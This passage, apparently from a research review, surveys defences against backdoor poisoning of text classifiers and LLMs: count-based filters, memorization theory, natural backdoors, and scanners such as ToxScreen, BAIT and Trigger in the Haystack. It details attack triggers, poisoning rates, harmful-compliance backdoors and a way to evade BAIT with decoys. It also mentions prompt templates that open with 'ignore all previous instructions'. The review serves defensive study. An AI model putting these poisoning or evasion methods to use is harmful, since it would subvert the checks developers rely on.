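The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends on the trigger. When He and colleagues filtered the film reviews by parse path alone, only 0.5 percent of the poisoned examples survived, or around 70, whether the trigger was a fixed sentence or a sentence structure. The ASR was still 100 percent for the fixed sentence but fell to 29.7 percent for the sentence structure, against 16.9 percent for a clean classifier. A fixed sentence is much easier to learn from a few dozen examples. In the news stories, DAN left about 240 of the restructured examples and the ASR was close to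 a clean classifier's, so the sentence-structure trigger there probably needs between 240 and 1,550 examples.

How well a backdoor survives filtering also depends on the model. The filter doesn't use the model, so He and colleagues could train several models on the same filtered data. In the filtered QNLI data, about 100 examples with the sentence-structure trigger remained. The ASR was 19.1 percent for BERT and 15.5 percent for a larger version of BERT, but 60.3 percent for RoBERTa, a better-trained model of similar design, and 51.7 percent for a larger RoBERTa. Size made little difference within either family. He and colleagues attribute the gap to RoBERTa's greater capability. If they are right, filters that leave some poisoned examples behind would protect today's more capable models less well.

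Counting again after filtering would catch the surviving poisoned examples in the florbix case, because 20 perfectly pure pairs still give a G² of about 195. But real filters remove the examples with the most conspicuous features, so the survivors are harder to detect. He and colleagues found this when they reversed the order of their combined filter on the film reviews. After the word filter had run, the trigger's parse paths no longer stood out, so the path filter added nothing, and the ASR was 35.7 percent instead of 29.7. Scoring words and paths separately on the *original* corpus, and removing whatever either one flagged, lowered it to 19.8 percent. The same change lowered accuracy on QNLI by more than a point. Recounting after each removal protects innocent words like "please", but when a trigger leaves two traces, it can also hide the second.

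This qualifies the argument from learnability. The filtered data still contained the association that the model learned, as it had to, but the association was now below a threshold that He and colleagues had set high to avoid flagging ordinary words.

### Backdoors as memorized elements

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang et al., 2025) reaches a similar view, starting from earlier findings that language models memorize whole passages that occur many times in their training data. Wang et al. argue that a backdoor is the same phenomenon on a smaller scale. The model memorizes one element that many examples share (a word, phrase, sentence structure or style), together with the output that goes with it.

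They support this with a theorem. Let *Nₑ* be the number of training examples that contain the trigger, *R̂* the model's error on those examples and *R* its expected error on new triggered inputs, where an error means failing to give the attacker's output. If training picks the model from a finite set of *d* candidates, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$R < \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln d+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

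As the trigger occurs more often, the last term shrinks, and the backdoor's performance on new inputs must be closer to its performance in training. The theorem does not prove Wang and colleagues' conclusion that repeated elements are *necessary* for a successful backdoor. It gives an upper bound on the error, so it guarantees success with many copies but does not rule out success with few. The bound is also far too loose to apply to a real network. BERT has about 110 million weights of 32 bits each, which makes ln *d* about 2.4 billion, so the last term drops below 1 only when there are more than 1.2 billion planted examples.

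Their experiments are more persuasive. On a smaller version of the film-review set, with 6,920 examples, the ASR rose with the number of planted examples and stayed below 50 percent when they planted 25 or fewer.

The defender first lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5 percent of the training examples, whatever the output. In the film reviews, this reduces 15,104 distinct words to 368 candidates. The defender lists sentence structures and styles the same way, using a parser and a style classifier to identify them. The defender then adds each candidate to examples that lack it and checks how often a classifier trained on the suspect data predicts one particular label. If it does so more than 85 percent of the time, the defender treats the candidate as a trigger, deletes every example that contains it, and retrains.

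Unlike PMI, this method's counting step ignores the output. "The" is a candidate because it is common, and only the test on the trained model rules it out. That test measures how a word affects the classifier's prediction, whereas PMI measures only what the word occurs with. However, the method requires a second training run, and it can find only words above a minimum frequency. Florbix occurs in 0.25 percent of the pairs, so it would never make the list of candidates, although it has the highest possible PMI.

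Wang and colleagues tested the method with BERT on three datasets and four kinds of trigger: a nonsense word, a sentence, a sentence structure and the style of the Bible. The average ASR fell from 93.4 to 11.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 92.7 to 91.9 percent. On the film reviews with a nonsense word as the trigger, the ASR after the defence was between 10 and 12 percent at every poisoning rate from 0.85 to 20 percent. The method also cut the ASR of clean-label poisoning from 96.4 to 10.8 percent.

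It also identified the planted trigger in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, including the structures and the style. In eleven of them it flagged nothing else. In the twelfth, which used a hate-speech dataset, it also flagged three sexist slurs, each of which was enough to make the classifier predict "offensive". No attacker had planted these slurs, which Wang and colleagues call natural backdoors. Deleting the examples did little harm. Still, even a test on the trained model cannot distinguish a planted shortcut from one that was already in the data.

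### Reruns and larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labelled data and from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. The most useful later check is *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li, He and colleagues, 2025), which used He and colleagues' filter as a baseline for its own defence. It trained RoBERTa-large on four datasets with 20 percent poison. When the triggers were inserted words or sentences, the model trained on filtered data again had about the same ASR as a clean one. Results for the sentence-structure trigger were again mixed, with an ASR of 35.7 percent on film reviews and 100 percent on news stories.

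*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) reports figures for the filter on film reviews and on a dataset of contradicting sentences that match those of Tong and colleagues to the last decimal. The figures very likely come from the same runs, so they probably don't provide a second confirmation. Both papers also used the published code for the filter, so they check the results but not the implementation.

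Tong and colleagues tested the filter against an attack that He and colleagues had left out, in which the attacker swaps ordinary words for synonyms. The filter hardly lowered the ASR, which stayed between 92 and 98 percent on all four datasets. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the filter's reliance on words and sentence structure, since the substitutes are also ordinary words. DeBITE, a filter from 2023, also tries to remove triggers of this kind by deleting words too closely tied to a label.

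Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their models in the ordinary way on poisoned data, and the synonym attack succeeded between 94.5 and 99.6 percent of the time. This is also evidence against the memorization account, which Wang and colleagues use to set such attacks aside. They argue that a model can't memorize so abstract a trigger in normal training, and that the attacks succeed only if the attacker controls the training process. The models must have learned something that the poisoned texts share, other than a word or parse path that stood out.

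Evidence on models that follow instructions is thinner. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) proposes a defence based on word counts in the fine-tuning data. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) give its score for a word *w* and an output token *t*:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(w,t)=\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{output}=t)}{P(w\mid \text{output}\neq t)}$$

This measure is similar to PMI, which has *P(w)* in the denominator. When bad outputs are rare, the two nearly agree for common words. In the florbix corpus, "please" scores 1.00 bits on this measure and 0.98 on PMI. But florbix itself scores infinity on this measure because it never occurs with a normal answer, so the score needs smoothing. The study used FLAN-T5, an instruction-following model from 2022, on four sentiment datasets, so the output to be counted was still close to a label.

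Wang and colleagues came closest to a test on a modern assistant with an experiment on Alpaca 7B, an early chat model with 7 billion parameters. The attack poisoned 1 percent of the instruction data to make the model speak negatively whenever a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Their defence reduced the attack success rate from 44.5 percent to zero, while GPT-4's rating of the answers fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 10. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered one trigger and one attack, which worked less than half the time even without the defence. Deleting every example that contains the trigger would also remove any legitimate material about Biden.

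Later work has not filled the gap. *Cut the Deadwood Out* includes experiments on three 7-billion-parameter models, but those experiments leave out the counting filter. *GradSentry* (2026) studies filters for fine-tuning data using Llama 2 7B and compares its method with four others, none of which counts how often words occur with particular outputs. *Detection and Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for triggers among repeated words, but its test data are again film reviews.

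The missing experiment would probably give the expected result for an inserted word in labelled data. The filter uses only the corpus, so if it removes every planted example, a model of any size has nothing left from which to learn the trigger. The result is much harder to predict if the filter misses a few hundred examples. RoBERTa learned more from such leftover examples than BERT did, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, a number equal to barely 1 percent of the poisoned examples in the news stories.

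## The view that counts cannot tell a backdoor from an ordinary pattern

Even if a working trigger always scores near the top of the list, ordinary words may score just as high. On this view, a high score is good evidence of a pattern but very little evidence that an attacker planted it, because counts measure only how often two things occur together.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with image classifiers. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on the result were biased toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a test picture. This is a backdoor, even though every altered picture still showed a cat and was labelled "cat". The same effect can occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis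 ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball". The paper also cites earlier work in which adding deer antlers had the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

A detector that looks for features that influence the output would have to return all three. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the task is ill-defined without an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and that every existing defence relies on such an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form their own cluster inside the model, and others assume that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can break it. The filter from He and colleagues also relies on an assumption, through its cut-off for outlying words.

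Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a theorem to the same effect. Their detector has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real defender knows. It has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin flip. If the number is finite, the training set needs at least roughly

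$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples, where |𝒳| is the number of possible examples, *α* the tolerated error rate and *β* the permitted overlap between clean and planted data. For 20-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, with *β* at one half and *α* at 10 percent, that comes to about 10⁴⁰.

The theorem is less damaging to counting than this number suggests. It covers the worst case, and it requires only that planted examples follow a different distribution, not that a model learn anything from them. A working trigger has to recur, and counts pick that up. Pichler and colleagues themselves say that detection can succeed in specific settings. Their more practical complaint is that almost all defences report results only on backdoored models, so their false alarm rates on clean ones are unknown. (He and colleagues, who ran their filter on clean corpora,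 are an exception.)

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Strength here describes a feature's effect on the trained model. Let *g(k)* be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The strength at *k* is what one more example adds:

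$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For a trigger, *g*(0) is low because a clean model does not respond to it, and *g* is high once all the planted examples are in, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, with a fixed share of the planted examples present, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs equally often. If this is false, some other feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own, and they see no reason why a defence should prefer the planted one. This partly changes the defender's goal to finding the most dangerous feature, whatever its origin.

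To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small classifiers for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data. The assumption held well in seven attacks. When they scored images by the trigger's estimated strength, a poisoned image outranked a clean one at least 97 percent of the time. In the eighth attack, the figure was only 60.9 percent, because half of the poisoned images were already enough to teach the backdoor fully and adding one more had no effect. Training on 30 percent of the data instead raised the figure to 99.3 percent.

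Those figures require knowing which images are poisoned. The search a real defender would run ranked between 74 and 96 percent of such pairs correctly. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the images (a fifth in the eighth attack) still restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83 and 85 percent, while lowering accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

Training 100,000 large language models to check a corpus is impractical. A defender who reads a PMI or G² ranking from the top makes a similar assumption with much less computation, that the trigger scores higher than ordinary words. How reliable this assumption is depends on the ordinary words in the corpus.

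### Why the list of innocent words grows

Gardner and colleagues worked out how innocent associations arise and why more data doesn't remove them. Their model starts from ideal data, in which a word like "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. A person then builds a dataset as follows:

1. Draw a review from the ideal data.
2. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, reject it with probability *r* and draw again.
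3. Otherwise keep it.

Half of the drawn reviews with "amazing" are positive, and the person keeps all of those. The other half are negative, and only a share 1 − *r* of them survives. The positive share among the reviews that remain is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is one half when *r* = 0 and approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. If a person rejects one in ten, the share is 52.6 percent. Gardner and colleagues think the result resembles what human habits do to a dataset, though they do not think people literally work this way.

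Collecting more reviews leaves the share at 52.6 percent and makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs *n* times, the expected z-score is

$$z\approx\frac{r\sqrt n}{2-r}$$

With *r* = 0.1, the word passes a threshold of 5 at about 9,000 occurrences. With *r* = 0.01, it needs about 990,000, which is a lot for a dataset of film reviews but ordinary for a common word in a pretraining corpus. Each time the dataset doubles, so does every word's count, and more slightly biased words pass the threshold. This happens in SNLI, where a random 24 percent of the data contained far fewer significant words than the full set. Hiring more annotators helps with habits that differ from person to person, because those tend to cancel out, but not with habits that the annotators share.

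Word frequencies can differ significantly between two samples even when nobody has biased them. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and compared the frequency of each word with a chi-squared test. If words were scattered independently, the average error term in the test would be 0.5. For the ten most common words it was 18.8. Words are not scattered independently because a text tends to repeat the words of its topic, as a text about gardening repeats "soil". Counting each word once per example does not fully solve this, because examples can still share an author, a template or a source. Kilgarriff concludes that a significance test can separate random links from non-random ones, but not arbitrary links from those with a reason behind them.

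The strength of an association is a better guide than its statistical significance. With *r* = 0.1, the PMI of "amazing" stays at 0.07 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, however large the dataset grows. Kilgarriff likewise recommends simple thresholds on relative frequency when data are plentiful. In the florbix corpus, a defender who also requires a PMI of at least 3 bits would drop almost every word whose association is significant but weak. The objection then depends on innocent words whose associations are about as strong as a trigger's.

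### Innocent patterns that look planted

Such words are easy to find. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked words by their PMI with abuse in a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The dataset's creators had searched for terms likely to bring up abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should be football commentators. In another dataset, which was close to a random sample of Twitter, nearly all the top words were insults and swear words.

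A classifier trained on the first set learned the accidental association. Given 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it labeled 70 percent abusive, when at most 5 percent were. "Football" had become something close to a working trigger, though no one had planted it. The same could happen with fine-tuning data. If most of the harmful answers happen to concern one drug, the drug's name will get a score like a trigger's.

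Among the same tweets, one account wrote 99 percent of the racist ones, so any hashtag or misspelling unique to that writer would score near the maximum. Chatbot conversations also come disproportionately from a few users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 2 percent of the users who wrote fiction in *WildChat*, a public collection of such conversations, produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations.

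Boilerplate is an even bigger problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) defined a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. In a later release of WildChat, 774 templates accounted for 39 percent of all conversations, and the most common, instructions for a chatbot in a game's group chat, occurred 200,698 times. Two of the ten most common were for screening or summarising job advertisements, but they looked like attacks because they began with an order to ignore all previous instructions and then pointed to a special text marker.

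Near-duplicates inflate every score because the formulas count copies as independent evidence. If a scraper had stored the marzipan question 250 times, marzipan would have 250 flagged pairs and no others, the same as florbix. Removing duplicates first would leave marzipan with one pair, while florbix would keep its 250 because its questions all differ. This takes little work. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted seven-word sequences in the opening prompts of WildChat, inspected the most frequent by hand, and found one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations.

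*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that larger models learn such accidents. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public. In several training examples, the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refused a range of harmless questions about the phone. In about 250 other examples, the assistant corrects a false premise, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model wrongly replied that he had not invented it. These false denials became rarer when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the false-premise examples, or added questions with true premises.

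Formal vocabulary similarly made Tülu 3 write unrequested code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 percent of them in a single coding dataset. The model also learned a stock closing phrase for maths answers, which *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traced to the same data. Murray and colleagues measured several other learned quirks in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Neither scale nor later reinforcement learning removed them. The objection therefore applies to large language models better than most of the evidence for counting does.

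### The birthday cakes in CC3M

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) proposes that natural backdoors, like the slurs Wang and colleagues found, are widespread in models trained on clean data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) also cites evidence of them in models of computer code. One of the clearest cases comes from CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images. Developers use it to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with text.

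Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested a detector for planted images that scores each image by how isolated it is among the model's internal representations. They ran it on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that were still online, without planting anything, and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, or about 0.03 percent of the dataset, which is more than the 0.01 percent poisoning rate they needed to plant a backdoor with a small patch.

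They then searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption, and pasted it onto ordinary test images. The pattern succeeded 92.4 percent of the time on their own model and 98.9 percent on a public model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M. These rates suggest that both models had learned an exploitable shortcut, but they don't show that an original cake picture would work as well, because the pattern was optimised against each model.

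Huang and colleagues did not use counts, but a score based on counts would have been extreme for the cakes. If a defender flagged that caption, and the cake pictures appeared with no other caption, their PMI would be about 11.5 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for florbix.

### What the defender knows besides the counts

The argument from Khaddaj and colleagues applies to a defender who assumes nothing, but the defender of a text corpus has several other kinds of information. One is the output flag. Most strong associations in a corpus lead to acceptable outputs, so the flag removes many innocent words from the list. For example, a defender who flags gibberish never has to consider "elucidate", which is associated with code. The flag does not remove innocent words whose outputs are bad, such as "football" in the abusive tweets or "iPhone 13" among needless refusals.

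Records of where each example came from deal with many of the rest. Suppose one supplier provided 2,500 of the 100,000 pairs in the florbix corpus, and a faulty export garbled 500 of its answers. "Elucidate" occurs in 500 pairs, all from this supplier, and 100 of them have garbled answers. Since 20 percent of the supplier's answers are garbled with or without the word, its PMI within that source is zero, even though across the corpus its PMI is 4.32 bits and its *z* about 43. Limiting the number of posts per author, as Wiegand and colleagues suggest, similarly helps against personal signatures.

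Scoring within sources can also hide a real trigger. If florbix arrived in a batch that contained only planted pairs, every answer in the batch would be gibberish, and florbix would score zero there too. A defender therefore has to investigate sources with an unusual share of flagged outputs as well as unusual words.

The remaining kind of information is common sense about whether there is any reason for a word to predict the output. Wiegand and colleagues picked out 25 words unrelated to abuse from the 100 with the highest PMI. Removing these 25 words, a tiny part of the vocabulary, lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 80.5 to 74.7. The researchers also recommend testing a classifier on a second dataset, because accidental patterns from collecting one dataset rarely appear in another.

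Both checks identify words that *shouldn't* predict the output, and a planted nonsense word would fail them just as "commentator" does. The explanation for "commentator" came from unusually careful documentation of how the tweets were collected. Common sense can also miss a real trigger, because an attacker can choose one with an obvious link to the output, as with the hats on cats, which gives a reviewer little reason for suspicion.

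If 300 words survive the statistical tests and a reviewer spends five minutes reading examples of each, the review takes 25 hours, and each additional kind of bad output needs its own list. A team can afford that for a fine-tuning set that cost far more to collect. Grouping words that come from the same examples shortens the review, because the reviewer can judge all the words in a template at once, and testing candidates on a trained model can shorten the list further. The objection is hardest to answer for pretraining text, where the lists would be much longer and the records of where the text came from much poorer.

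How much the objection matters also depends on what the defender wants. A defender who has to decide whether a supplier tampered with the data needs more than counts, but one who only wants a well-behaved model can often act without knowing. Huang and colleagues are probably right to call the birthday-cake backdoor unintentional, but a developer can delete the 798 pictures either way.

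## The view that the trained model is the better place to look

A developer can delete 798 birthday-cake pictures only if it still has the dataset. Many people who want to know whether a model carries a backdoor have only the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, mention buyers without rights to the training data and small companies that fine-tune a model someone else built. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a blog post about ToxScreen that a defender should not count on having the data, because training data are easy to check and an attacker would probably delete the planted examples after training. This is plausible for an attacker inside the company that trains the model, but an outsider who slips examples into a scraped corpus cannot delete them from the developer's copy.

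Even when a defender has the corpus, word counts show only which associations a model could have learned. In the florbix corpus, "please" has a z-score of 14, but a model trained on that corpus may not react to the word. A model can also react to words that the counts would miss, for example when the backdoor was already in the base model. In one ToxScreen attack, the training prompts refer to Joe Biden only by phrases such as "POTUS Joe", but the full name still works as a trigger. A defender who has the model can test for these reactions directly, for example by adding "please" to some questions and reading the answers.

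This defender still needs to know which outputs would be bad. Hughes and colleagues point out that the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but harms nobody. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would return many harmless phrases like this one. They therefore assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, which a defender also needs to know to set the output flag before counting.

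### Trying candidate triggers on poisoned models

ToxScreen is a collection of roughly 800 models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned to measure how well a defender can recover a trigger. They fine-tuned six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Planted examples made up 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training data, usually 10. For each configuration they also trained a control model on the same data without the planted examples.

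The attacks make a model do one of four things when the trigger is present: comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts "safe", answer in an extremely negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The trigger can be the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a group of phrases for one politician, or a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. In the attacks on a named person, any mention of that person triggers the behavior. The defender has the weights and knows the attack's aim, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and does not know whether the model is poisoned.

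The backdoors worked better in some models than in others. The strongest attack on each model produced harmful compliance on 22 to 82 percent of triggered prompts. The negative tone appeared in 71 to 85 percent of triggered answers from four of the models, but in only 5 percent from the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 percent from the 70-billion one.

The simplest way to recover a trigger was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts that the model had not seen in training, and ranked the candidates by ASR. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a planted trigger produced harmful compliance 97 percent of the time and ranked first.

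A real defender could not add the trigger to the pool. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random draw of 24,000 has a 19 percent chance of including any particular one, and a phrase such as "the year is 2027" is not in the vocabulary. So the result measures how well a defender can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates, which is easier than finding it. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in the prompt during training. This probably helped less than adding the trigger to the pool, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position has little effect on the response.

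A gradient-based search does not need a pool. One such method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a string of five tokens and replaces tokens over up to 300 rounds. It uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three gradient-based methods in ToxScreen recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without using a backdoor.

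### Why innocent tokens also score well

Jailbreaks also make the token ranking less reliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the trigger scored 97 percent, the median random token scored 53 percent. In a Qwen3 4B model poisoned to misjudge harmful prompts, 97 percent of the random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place there is uninformative. In the harmful-compliance attack on Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked 345th. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the planted trigger could cause harmful answers in backdoored models. A high ASR, like a high PMI, is therefore weak evidence that someone planted the token.

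Hughes et al. find this partly reassuring, because a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a developer might decline to deploy it. They also found that poisoning changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points. But they measured that change against a matched clean model, which the defender they assume does not have.

Words with an ordinary link to the output can also hide a trigger in the trained model. Li and colleagues trained a small instruction-following model to judge film reviews, poisoning 0.5 percent of the negative ones with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The backdoor worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one pushed the model toward "positive" when added to a negative review. "Seriously" came 830th, behind tokens such as "Effective" and "adept". This problem is similar to the one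 Gardner and colleagues found in SNLI.

Li and colleagues address this by measuring how a token changes the model's internal representation of a review. Adding "adept" to a negative review moves its representation toward those of real positive reviews. Adding "seriously" changes the model's prediction but moves the representation much less in that direction. Penalising tokens for this movement raised "seriously" to second place in the ranking.

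Hughes and colleagues use a different correction. Let *B* be a number, read from the model's internal state, that is high when the model is about to refuse. They measure how strongly *B* depends on the weights and the input together, and compare that value with and without the candidate *c*:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|$$

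Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x_c* for a prompt with the candidate and *x_∅* for the same prompt without it. The double bars measure the largest effect in any one direction. When a model refuses, σ₁ is large because the refusal mechanism is active. A backdoor bypasses that mechanism, so σ₁ drops and the ratio falls below 1. Most jailbreaks lower the ratio less. Keeping only high-ASR candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. However, the method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the results may have influenced the choice of the looser value. The earlier blog post reports that a scan of this kind recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

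### Using the model and the labels together

A defender who has both the corpus and a model can combine evidence from the two. Chen and Dai (2020) did this before large language models were common, in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. They used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. They scored each word by how much the summary changed when the network read the word, plus how much the final summary changed when they deleted it. They kept the five highest-scoring words in each training example as its keywords.

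They then grouped the keywords by label. For a keyword *k* that came from *N* examples with label *c*, out of *n* training examples in all, the suspicion score is

$$g(k,c)=\bar f(k)\cdot\log_{10}N\cdot\log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{N}$$

where *f̄(k)* is the keyword's average effect on the network. A keyword from a single example scores zero because log 1 is zero, so marzipan could never reach the top. The two count factors together are largest when the keyword comes from a tenth of the data, and they fall again for more frequent words. Unlike PMI, the formula does not compare the count with what chance predicts. It relies on the network to give innocent words a low *f̄*.

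The defender removes every example whose five keywords include the top-scoring one, then retrains the classifier. Chen and Dai tried this on 24 poisoned classifiers, from four datasets and six trigger sentences such as "time flies like an arrow". The top keyword always came from the trigger sentence. The filter removed over 91 percent of the planted examples in each case, and over 90 percent of what it removed was planted. The ASR fell from above 92 percent to at most 14.7 percent. The highest remaining rates were on film reviews, where even a clean classifier gets about 13 percent of ordinary reviews wrong. On clean datasets, the method discarded between 0.9 and 6.9 percent of the examples.

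Deleting words one at a time requires an extra run of the network for each word. The film-review set has 25,000 reviews averaging 231 words, so the defender has to run the network about 5.8 million extra times. That is manageable for a small LSTM but would take a lot of computing power for a large language model.

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, reduce the cost by using a small temporary classifier, which they train on a balanced sample of the suspect data. For each word *w*, they take all the examples that contain it and have the suspected target label, and average the effect of deleting it:

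$$\bar S(w)=\frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w}\bigl(f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w)\bigr)$$

*T_w* is that set of examples, *f_c(x)* is the classifier's raw score for the target label, and *x∖w* is the text without the word. The defender flags words whose average is above a chosen percentile. This cut-off will flag some words even in a clean corpus. The defender then deletes the target-label examples that contain the flagged words, discards the temporary classifier and trains the real model. This process adds 19 to 32 percent to training time.

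SCOUT may have an advantage over counting when the trigger is an ordinary word. In one attack, Afane and colleagues made "fever" the trigger for a diagnosis related to high blood pressure. Real patients with many other illnesses also have fever, which lowers the word's purity and therefore its PMI. SCOUT averages only over examples with the target label, so those other patients do not lower its score for the word. With SCOUT, the ASR fell from 69–96 percent to 25–31 percent, depending on the classifier.

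Against more familiar attacks, with 5 to 10 percent poison, the results ranged widely:

| Trigger | ASR after SCOUT (percent) |
|---|---|
| Rare words | 3 to 24 |
| Inserted sentence | 0 to 27 |
| Sentence structure | 9 to 56 |
| Biblical style | 42 to 67 |

Deleting one word barely changes a sentence's structure or style, which probably explains the last two rows. None of the four rival defences in the comparison counts how often words occur with labels, so there is no direct evidence on whether using the classifier's reactions works better than simply counting. The test models were also small. The largest was a chatbot with 1 billion parameters, on which SCOUT cut the ASR only from 90 to 52 percent.

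### Recovering the attacker's output or the planted text

Another approach searches for the backdoor's output before searching for its trigger. A model trained on many copies of one bad answer tends to complete that answer when given its first word, even without the trigger. The scanner in *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If the same continuation has an average probability above 0.9 across the prompts, the scanner reports a backdoor.

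Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. On the main set of open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while five methods that search for the trigger by optimisation averaged about 0.61. ROC-AUC is roughly the chance that a poisoned model scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A scan took less than 400 seconds for 7-billion-parameter models with a 32,000-token vocabulary, and about 2,400 seconds for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. Because the scanner needs only output probabilities, it also worked on three OpenAI models through the company's interface.

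An attacker can evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the bad answer through ordinary answers. In a test where 20 percent of the training data was poisoned and another 20 percent consisted of these decoys, the scanner's score fell just below 0.9, while the attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time. However, the model's performance on normal tasks dropped by a third. BAIT is also limited to finding one fixed answer, or close paraphrases of it, but a model that complies with every harmful request gives a different bad answer each time. When BAIT recovers an answer, a defender who also has the corpus could use it as the output flag for the PMI counts.

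*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts the planted examples from the model itself. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and generates continuations under 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples this way, trigger included, and the models that the paper examines most closely reproduced planted examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner then groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It inserts each fragment into ordinary prompts and measures how the model's attention and output change. The signs of a trigger are low attention from the prompt to the fragment, more predictable output, and output that is very different from usual.

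This is also a counting method, but its corpus comes from the model. According to the AI News report *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to write insecure code. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

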